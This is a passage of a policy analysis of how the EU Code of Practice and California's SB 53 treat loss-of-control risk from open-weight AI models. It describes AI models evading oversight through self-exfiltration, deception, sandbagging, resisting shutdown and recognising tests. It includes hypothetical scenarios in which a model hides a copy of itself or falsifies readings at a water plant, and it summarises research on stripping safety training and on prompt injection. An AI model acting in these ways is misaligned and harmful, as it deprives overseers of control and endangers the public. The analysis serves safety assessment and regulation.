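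Commentators also disagree about whether a loss of control must hurt someone to count as an incident. The statute requires death or bodily injury, and a summary in the National Law Review gives the same requirement. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists loss of control over the system as an incident in itself, and the Future of Privacy Forum includes cases of major property damage. The July draft counted financial loss and property damage, but according to the September analysis, legislators narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

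The extent of the original developer's responsibility for what others do with the model is also disputed. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide to an earlier draft of the bill, open-source developers "would not be held responsible for controlling models after public release". That reading was based partly on a clause that limited incident-response plans to models the developer controls. The final law omits that clause but still doesn't require developers to control other people's copies.

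*More on SB 53* argues that the original developer might have to publish a new transparency report if someone else substantially modifies its model. It proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the legislature did not add one. The concern seems exaggerated because the duty applies to a frontier developer "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the modified version, and a developer does not deploy a version that somebody else made and published.

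The committee's July amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control in a critical incident. The enacted text doesn't require this, so an open-weight developer doesn't have to tell the public that it can't shut down downloaded copies, though that limit may be obvious to specialists.

### Who the Code's "humans" are

The Code's glossary doesn't define "humans", which hardly matters for a hosted model because the developer can act for everyone by switching it off. With open weights, the number of people involved can be very large. Tech Policy Press' *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, written during the debate over SB 1047, cites more than eight million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 in one month.

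"Humans" can't mean only the developer's staff. If it did, every open release would be a loss of control from the moment of upload, however harmless the model, yet the Code repeatedly treats public download as a legitimate way to release a model. It would be just as odd to count the developer until release and nobody afterwards, because the risk would then no longer count when it is hardest to correct.

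The word could instead mean whoever runs a given copy, which fits the glossary's broad definition of "use". On this reading, publishing the weights may increase human control when operators are competent. A company that runs its own copy can retrain, inspect and shut down the model, while a customer of a hosted model can usually do none of these things to the model itself. But this reading considers only one copy at a time. Each operator might be able to stop its own copy while nobody could stop a dangerous version spreading among thousands of operators.

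"Humans" could also mean people collectively. On this reading, publishing a model already involves some loss of control, because nobody can recall every copy. This would not count against every open model, because under the Code signatories are to resolve doubts about the list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. Both are low for a harmless model, even if nobody can recall it.

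A sensible assessment would combine the last two readings. The developer would ask whether each likely kind of operator, from a bank to a hobbyist, could keep control of a copy. It would then treat the impossibility of a recall as making any failure worse. Appendix 1.2 supports this approach, since it lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the matter. The chapter's drafters asked it to keep adding guidance on how to comply, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

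### Two scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to write "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, but lets them decide how many to write and in how much detail. They then use the scenarios to model how the harm could come about. The two invented examples below involve a model that a large developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, so both the Code of Practice and SB 53 apply.

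Before release, the developer uses its new model as an agent that runs experiments on the company's computers. Training has rewarded the model for finishing experiments, and staff often stop jobs that exceed their budget. The model copies its weights to a backup cluster that the monitoring software doesn't cover, and reports its jobs as complete. Staff shut down the copy they know about, but the hidden copy keeps working. It obtains passwords for a cloud provider and deletes other customers' data, worth more than $1 billion, to make room for its experiments.

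The scenario becomes loss of control under the Code once staff can no longer shut the model down, and its causes include self-replication and deception. Under the Code, the deleted data affects the estimate of severity, while under SB 53 it determines whether the scenario describes a catastrophic risk. If staff found the hidden copy the next morning, the model would have evaded its developer's control without causing the harm SB 53 requires. A developer therefore has to consider the scenario's worst plausible outcome before it can rule out SB 53. Deleted data probably counts as property, because the law includes intangible property, but it is less certain that income customers lose during an outage does.

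The deception could be a reportable incident even without the damage, provided it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause on internal use also applies. Open weights matter in this scenario only because a developer misled about its model's behaviour might then publish the model.

In a hypothetical case, a third-party contractor downloads the published model and retrains it to finish maintenance tasks without stopping for confirmation. The retraining uses little computing power. Several water companies install the contractor's version to run their treatment plants. At one plant, the model treats manual overrides as faults, changes the operators' passwords and reports normal readings while the disinfectant level falls. By the time engineers cut the power, 200 people are seriously ill.

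Under the Code, the plant's engineers are the humans who lost reliable control. They could still cut the power, but the false readings kept them from seeing any reason to. The sources of risk include access to physical systems, weak supervision and removable guardrails. The contractor used too little compute to become a provider under the Commission's guidelines, so the original developer's assessment may be the only one required. Although the developer could not have predicted this particular plant, it could have foreseen that people would retrain an agent to ask fewer questions.

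Under SB 53, the model evaded a user's control, and the 200 serious injuries exceed the law's minimum. The exclusion for other software shouldn't apply, since the model itself changed the passwords. The developer could best argue that the contractor's retraining was unforeseeable or was the real cause of the injuries. If the same fault had made 20 people ill at each of ten plants, the developer could also dispute that this was a single incident. The event fits the incident type for loss of control that causes bodily injury, but not the one for deception, because the model deceived the water company rather than its developer.

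The developer can also test for the second scenario before it publishes the weights, by checking whether a small amount of retraining for persistence makes the model resist people who try to override it.

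## Testing for misalignment before release

The Code requires signatories to test for loss of control before they place a model on the market, and it sets standards for the tests. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Neither text names a test for misalignment, so developers have to rely on recent research whose results are often hard to interpret.

### From information to a risk estimate

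Under Measure 3.1 of the Code, the developer starts by gathering information that doesn't depend on its own model, from sources such as research papers, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. This information should shape the tests. For example, if researchers have seen similar models switch off their monitoring, the developer has a reason to test for the same behaviour.

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Its examples include benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault so they can study it. Some testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour.

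For loss of control, the "and/or" gives a developer only a weak argument that it may test capabilities alone, because the Code names misalignment as one source of the risk and requires methods that suit the risk. The Code also requires the report to the AI Office to describe the model's propensities, and a developer that had tested only capabilities would have little to describe.

Measure 3.3 requires the developer to model how its scenarios could lead to harm. In the water-treatment example, the developer can test how a retrained model handles manual overrides, but it needs outside information to judge how closely plants supervise their software.

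The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm under Measure 3.4, either as numbers or as a label such as "moderate". With open weights, the probability depends heavily on how many people run the model. Suppose a copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident at any one plant. If 5,000 plants run copies and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39 percent. But the copies share the same faults, so several accidents could happen together. The developer can only guess the number of plants, and must explain such assumptions in its report.

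### How rigorous the tests have to be

CSET calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Most of the detail is in Appendix 3, whose standards apply to the full assessment before release but not to the lighter tests that developers run during training.

A test needs internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (it also predicts behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility. External validity is especially difficult to establish for misalignment, because a model that doesn't disable its monitoring in a test may still do so when a customer runs it. By contrast, a model that writes a working cyberattack in a test can presumably do so elsewhere. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

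Developers must also try hard to bring out the model's full range of behaviour, which the Code calls elicitation. They must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging, and give it the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use. Their elicitation skills must at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model. Because those people can retrain an open-weight model, its developer should also test retrained versions.

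The testers need relevant expertise, access to the model's internals where appropriate, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must be independent of the developer financially, operationally and in management. A developer may go without them if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes about eight weeks, so a developer should schedule both before it promises a release date.

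METR's example framework has sections on evaluation standards that developers can adapt, though METR warns that the document doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a good framework.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

Under SB 53, a large developer only has to run the tests its own framework describes. If the framework promises a shutdown test before every release, the developer breaks the law by skipping it. If the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", the developer could probably comply by running capability benchmarks.

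Readers can at least see from the transparency report whether anyone outside the company tested the model. A developer covered by both the Code and SB 53 could copy the Code's testing standards into its California framework. That would save work, but it would also turn voluntary standards into promises that California can enforce.

### What researchers have measured in open-weight models

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including ten open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu AI. They assume that loss of control requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They measured these factors with 29 tasks and multiplied the three scores, so a low score on any factor keeps the overall score low. The overall scores ranged from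 0.06 to 0.17, which they consider moderate.

They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when reviewing the record. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32 percent of the cases. In one scenario, MiniMax-M2.5 tricked another agent into handing over its login token and used it to copy a database of credentials.

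The models' total scores correlated strongly with their average failure rates (r = 0.84), though 13 models is a small sample. The correlation across individual scenarios was weaker (r = 0.57).

Some of the prompts pushed the models hard toward misbehavior. In one case, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B hid a copy of malicious code and left it out of its report to the security team, but its instructions had told it to hide the code. This is stronger evidence of obedience to a harmful instruction than of a tendency to act against the operator. The 32 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Qwen3.5-27B would misbehave in ordinary use.

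The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a series of risk reports. The February 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 models, seven of them open-weight. It also summarises the laboratory's earlier tests of honesty and sandbagging.

In the honesty test, researchers first establish what a model believes, then pressure it to say something else, and finally ask whether it was honest. About 83 percent yielded, though the summary doesn't make clear whether this is a share of models or of answers. In the sandbagging test, researchers told models to reach a set score below their usual one on a knowledge exam. Models that were better at following instructions were also better at underperforming. This shows that they can hide their abilities when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted.

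Another set of tests examined carelessness more than deception. It measured how often agents reused unsafe tools that they had made themselves, and how often they fell for malicious code on the software platform GitHub. The researchers repeated both tests with a safety reminder in the prompt. These are the percentages of unsafe outcomes that Liu and colleagues report for the open-weight models:

| Model | Unsafe tool reuse | With reminder | Malicious code | With reminder |
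|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 44 | 32 | 93 | 60 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 40 | 52 | 88 | 87 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 52 | 48 | 82 | 66 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 52 | 44 | 89 | 89 |

The reminder cut the malicious-code figure to about 3 percent for two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It had little effect on Doubao, a closed model from ByteDance, whose figure was still 83 percent, so closed weights alone don't explain the difference. An open-weight developer would be unwise to rely on operators' prompts to make up for a model's faults.

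The laboratory got a more encouraging result with agents built on four open-weight models. The agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own instruction files. MiniMax-M2.1 was particularly active in rewriting its file. The researchers then gave that rewritten file to all four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell for every model, including from 53 to 33 percent for Qwen3-32B, but for two of the models only one fewer attack succeeded. The attacks also tested resistance to a stranger's instructions, which is different from accepting correction by the operator.

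For self-replication, the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considers the model's surroundings, its capabilities, and whatever causes the loss of control, such as a badly specified goal. In the test, an agent has to keep an online service running as demand changes. A newer version adds an automated process that keeps shutting services down. The agent has a reason to copy itself but is never told to, which makes this a good design for measuring propensity.

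The evidence on resistance to shutdown is disputed. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered the questions after the shutdown request. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls their study the most comprehensive so far, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Huang and colleagues measured a related tendency, self-preservation, and found that it varied considerably between models, so a developer can't assume that another company's result applies to its own model.

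### Comparing a new model with an earlier one

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces a developer's duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify for reduced duties on cyberattacks but not on loss of control.

A reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full assessment and had its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model released before July 2025 can therefore qualify even if nobody tested it for loss of control.

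Another company's open-weight model can serve as the reference if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment. The weights alone will rarely be enough, because a full assessment also covers how the other company trained the model.

The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to occur.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The Code allows minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
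- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, either before release or through free access afterwards, and doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report. Appendix 2 doesn't exempt the developer from running its own tests, though under the Code the developer need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

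A hosted model is a doubtful reference for an open-weight one. Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model or run it where the developer can't switch it off, so publishing it creates materially different scenarios from hosting, even if the two models are otherwise identical. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped duties, and many people may have downloaded the new model by then.

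Lower benchmark scores are some evidence of lower loss-of-control risk, since a model that can't set up a server is unlikely to copy itself to one. They are much weaker evidence about a model's propensities. Huang and colleagues found Qwen3-14B markedly weaker than the other models at autonomous work and hacking, yet its total risk score was comparable to MiniMax-M2.5's. Because the total is the product of the component scores, Qwen3-14B must have scored worse than MiniMax-M2.5 on motive and evasion combined. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often in the simulations. Liu and colleagues likewise report that honesty differed among models of similar size and accuracy.

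The condition about known differences is supposed to cover this gap, but a developer that has never measured its models' propensities won't know of any. The Code partly addresses the problem by requiring a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information. For loss of control, the AI Office could reasonably insist that the developer run the same propensity tests on both models before it claims the exemption.

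### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. But many models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grows predictably with model size in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Phi-3 families.

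Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction for each layer:

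direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

They then used a linear probe, which measured how far the activations for new prompts pointed in that direction. In every model, the probe at the best layer had at least a 70 percent chance of ranking a random real conversation as more "real" than a random question from an honesty benchmark, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Choosing the best layer inflates the result, and the probe may partly have detected differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. However, random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

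The models rarely showed in their answers that they recognised a test. Another AI model checked 3,000 answers to test questions from each model for signs of this awareness and, for every model, found none in at least 93.9 percent of them. A developer that only reads what its model writes could easily conclude that the model doesn't recognise tests.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if a faulty model could recognise the test and behave well in it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model switches off monitoring on long jobs. It runs a test that would expose a faulty model 90 percent of the time and never flags a sound one. If the model passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 2 percent. Now suppose a faulty model would recognise 70 percent of such tests and behave well in those. The test would then expose it only 27 percent of the time,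 and a pass would lower the chance of a fault only to about 15 percent.

But a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes recognising that someone is monitoring them, but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strong awareness but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against its monitors. Recognising the test could also make a model's result look worse than it should, if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a story and plays the villain.

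Heidari and colleagues cite a case, described by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. They could also try to alter the model's activations directly so that it treats a test as real. When Heidari and colleagues tried this kind of steering on four models, steering towards "evaluation" made the models mention tests more often, but steering the other way didn't consistently reduce these mentions, which were already rare. It is therefore unclear whether steering can make a test more trustworthy.

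### What outsiders can learn from published weights

Supporters of open release can reply that published weights are the best remedy for unreliable tests, because outsiders can check the results themselves and the developer can't prevent an embarrassing finding by refusing access. Research on evaluation awareness supports this argument. According to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues used Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for the first study of evaluation awareness to examine a model's internals.

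Outsiders can learn even more when a developer publishes versions from several stages of training, as the developer of the Olmo models did. Heidari and colleagues compared these versions to see how Olmo's ability to distinguish tests from real use developed, which the final weights alone would not have revealed. They found that Olmo could already make the distinction after its initial training. The distinction became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then remained fairly stable.

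Outsiders can also try to repair a model. Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B to reduce the misaligned motives on which it had scored worst, including self-preservation. Its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 percent, while its average on five general benchmarks dropped only from 86.2 to 85.7. When they also gave the monitor information about the model's weaknesses, the failure rate fell to 22 percent. That rate is still high, and the repair helps only people who install the retrained model.

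Internal inspection can't yet replace tests of behaviour. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, the probe's readings barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models it was no stronger than with a random direction. The probe's readings suggest that a model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't show how that will affect its behaviour.

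The largest model in that study had 49 billion parameters, and the researchers limited their steering experiments to four models because of the computing power required. Kimi-K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Independent researchers may find the riskiest models the hardest to inspect, even when they can download the weights.

A developer can get this kind of scrutiny without publishing the weights. Under Appendix 3, outside evaluators should have access to a model's activations where appropriate, and a developer can arrange that privately. Evaluators chosen by the developer may be less varied and less critical than the public, but they can report a fault while the developer can still fix it. A developer that intends to publish the weights could give them to several independent teams a few weeks early and postpone the release if the teams find a serious fault.

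## Deciding on release and choosing safeguards that survive it

After estimating the risk of loss of control, a developer has to decide whether to release the model. The Code sets a test for this decision, while SB 53 holds large developers to a procedure they write themselves. For open-weight models, the decision depends heavily on which safeguards still work after other people modify the model, and experiments so far suggest that few do.

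### The Code's test for release

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory divides each systemic risk into levels, called tiers, and explains in its safety framework how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A signatory can use other criteria for some risks if tiers don't suit them, but it must use tiers for the four specified risks, which include loss of control.

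The text by Samwald and colleagues bases tiers on capabilities and lets developers add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A developer could therefore define loss-of-control tiers without mentioning misalignment. There is a reasonable case for doing so with an open-weight model, since anyone can change its propensities by retraining it. But a capability tier only marks the point at which misalignment would become dangerous. Once a model has passed that point, its developer must base any claim that the risk is acceptable on the model's propensities, its safeguards or how people will use it.

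The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed something, and safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A developer can estimate how often users get around a hosted model's safeguards, but if it releases the weights, it should assume that some operators will remove every safeguard they can.

Suppose a developer decides that a model reaches a tier when it completes half of a set of tasks that require it to install a working copy of itself on a new server. The version the developer plans to publish completes 20 percent, partly because it refuses some of the tasks. After the developer's testers retrain the model, it completes 42 percent, and the developer expects better agent software to add about 10 points within a few months. That would bring the score to about 52 percent, so the developer should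 treat the model as having reached the tier.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Withdrawal and recall can't reach downloaded copies, and a stricter licence deters only people who are willing to follow it. An open-weight developer therefore has to make almost the whole decision before release. A company might reasonably host a model whose risks look acceptable now but doubtful in six months, because it can take the model down in time, but it could not justify publishing the weights on those grounds.

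The Code doesn't define "acceptable", so a developer could set its tiers so high that no model reaches them, but it would have to justify them in a framework that the AI Office can read. The developer must also approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, but it could still choose the tiers after seeing the first test results.

### California's version of the decision

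*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards when a model reaches them. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy".

As with testing, the developer then only has to keep its own promises. If its framework says senior staff will review the test results, the developer complies once they have reviewed them, whatever they decide.

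Developers can also change their frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, it could loosen a threshold, publish a model's weights the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Public criticism of the change could still lead the company to withdraw a hosted model, but the company could not recall weights it had already published.

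### Which of the Code's safeguards still work

Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the developer must take its release strategy into account. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore be adequate when the developer hosts the model but not when it publishes the weights. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test the safeguard, including against retraining.

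The measure gives eight examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory.

| Safeguard | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Partly. It can keep knowledge out of a model for a long time, but there is less reason to expect this for propensities. |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Only on services whose operators choose to do it. |
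| Training the model to behave safely | Yes in unmodified copies, but retraining can remove it cheaply. |
| Staging access | Only until the developer publishes the weights. |
| Offering safety tools to other people | Yes, for those who use them. |
| Techniques that give high-assurance numerical guarantees | A guarantee about the original weights would not automatically cover a retrained version. |
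| Systems for safe interaction among AI agents, such as model identification | Partly. Other services can turn away unidentified agents, but an operator can remove or fake an identifier. |
| Emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning easier to follow | Operators can use them on their own copies, but retraining may undo them. |

Input and output filters don't come with a model's weights. According to the news site Forkast, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, and people who host the model themselves bypass the safeguards on Moonshot's service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and on another company's service that ran the official weights without such a filter. The second service also had the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so comparing the two can't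 isolate the effect of the filter.

Some monitoring can continue after a developer publishes the weights. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, notes that people can run open-weight models through cloud services, often the developer's own, as well as on their own machines. Cloud companies can filter and log the traffic they handle. A developer could encourage this but couldn't count on it in its risk assessment, because users who dislike the filter can move elsewhere.

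Staged access is the most useful safeguard on the list for an open-weight developer. The Code's examples include limiting access to vetted users, expanding it gradually and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A developer could host the model for several months, study how it behaves on long, real tasks, and publish the weights only if nothing serious turns up. While hosting the model, it could still correct a fault for every user.

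A hosted trial shows little about modified versions, though. To learn more, the developer could let selected customers retrain the model on its servers and watch the results. This carries some risk too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that researchers have removed a closed model's safety training through its developer's retraining service. But the developer can shut down a bad version if it hosts the model.

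Safety tools for downstream operators are worth offering because many organisations reuse models that others have retrained. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) calls this a supply-chain risk, since an organisation may install a retrained model without repeating the original safety training. It proposes a patch that requires no further training, though it protects a model only if the operator applies it. The study focuses on versions of two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters.

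### How easily people can remove safety training

Researchers have known for years that people can remove a model's refusals cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an early experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. The cost is probably lower now. On the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, retraining a model with 49 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes one Nvidia H100 chip about 17 hours, which costs about $50 if the chip rents for $3 an hour.

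*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, against nine kinds of tampering. Some simulated an attacker, and others simulated ordinary, harmless retraining. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high scores to specific and convincing help.

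They made 40 attempts for each combination of model and method and kept the most harmful result, counting only attempts in which the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10 percent. This condition matters because aggressive retraining can badly damage a model. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's score from 59 to 18 percent, leaving a model that complied with harmful requests but might not have been very useful.

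Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one method. The most effective method averaged 0.84. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Even harmless retraining weakened the safeguards, so an operator can damage them accidentally.

These scores measure safeguards against misuse. A model that answers a dangerous question after retraining is obeying its new operator, and may still accept correction and shutdown. But developers often train models to accept correction in much the same way as they train them to refuse dangerous requests, by rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour late in training. Without evidence to the contrary, a developer should expect both behaviours to be about equally fragile.

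Betley and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that retraining can cause misalignment. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o, a closed model, did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, and the effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that later work has also produced it in realistic training.

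For loss of control, this may be more worrying than the deliberate removal of refusals, because it can happen by accident. A company might retrain a model on its own flawed records and deploy it without realising that it has become misaligned. The original developer can check for this before release by retraining its model on several narrow sets of bad examples and testing its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

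### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers and researchers try to train models so that later retraining can't easily remove the safeguards. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, when other researchers attack these kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred retraining steps (small updates to the weights). Published papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps.

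Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models with about 8 billion parameters. None reliably withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. With four of the seven, the average harmfulness score after malicious retraining was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In a separate test of a ready-made model defended with a method called TAR, the defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, that model scored only about 18 percent on the general test, against about 45 percent for the undefended one.

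The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful examples in the data. Once tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth having against accidents, such as a few bad examples in a company's records, but a risk assessment that has to allow for determined attackers shouldn't rely much on it.

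Filtering the training data has worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 percent of documents from the main training data. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

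They then tried to teach the models the missing material, using 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still knew substantially less about it than an unfiltered model. Their resistance was more than ten times that of earlier defences, although the researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not many in absolute terms. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the harmless research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

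The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

Filtering may not do the same for misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not for propensities, which don't depend on particular facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. It might still be useful for a developer to remove detailed descriptions of how companies monitor their models, since a misaligned model could exploit that knowledge.

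Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only what the training data contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, for example, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or secretly to its own. Some of the questions closely matched the documents that the researchers had added, while others covered topics for which they had written none. These are the percentages of misaligned answers before any further training:

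| Training data | Questions matching added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories and articles about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The added documents made up about 1 percent of the data. All the models then went through the same further training. When the researchers instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the aligned examples chose the misaligned answer 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model with ordinary data. The method lowered scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. It also worked when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1 percent of the initial training, so a developer could try it on a mostly trained model.

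The further training slightly worsened the best model's score. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in that training, which mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, while their own documents concerned deception and power-seeking.

With open weights, the improvement needs to survive retraining by other people. Tice and colleagues report that it survived harmless retraining but did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their models were also too weak for long tasks with tools, so the scores show which action a model chooses in a written scenario, not what it would do when carrying out a task. The method is cheap enough to be worth adopting, but it doesn't yet justify telling a regulator that a published model will stay aligned.

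### When the duty to protect the weights ends

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. The duty also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code's glossary classifies this as an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Required protections include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and running models in isolated environments.

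The duty ends for a model when the developer publishes its weights. Commitment 6 also entirely exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that the public can download. When one developer publishes a very capable model, other signatories are therefore released from this duty for their weaker models, even if they keep those weights private.

The exemption makes sense for theft, because a criminal gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It makes much less sense for self-exfiltration, because people lose control of the escaped model whether or not they could have downloaded a better one. The exemption depends only on relative capabilities, so a weaker model with a strong tendency to evade oversight qualifies as easily as a harmless one.

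The exemption doesn't remove the duty under Measure 4.1 to keep the risk of loss of control acceptable. A signatory that has found signs of self-exfiltration in its tests would still need safeguards against it, and isolation is an obvious choice. But the signatory could choose its own safeguards instead of meeting the detailed list in the Code's Appendix 4.

It can also be hard to tell which of two models is inferior. The Code doesn't specify whether a model has to be weaker in every respect or only overall. In a preliminary evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of closed American models on a small set of benchmarks. It switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. A signatory seeking the exemption would need a similar comparison that covers more than hacking. It should be wary of claiming the exemption if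 the margins of error overlap.

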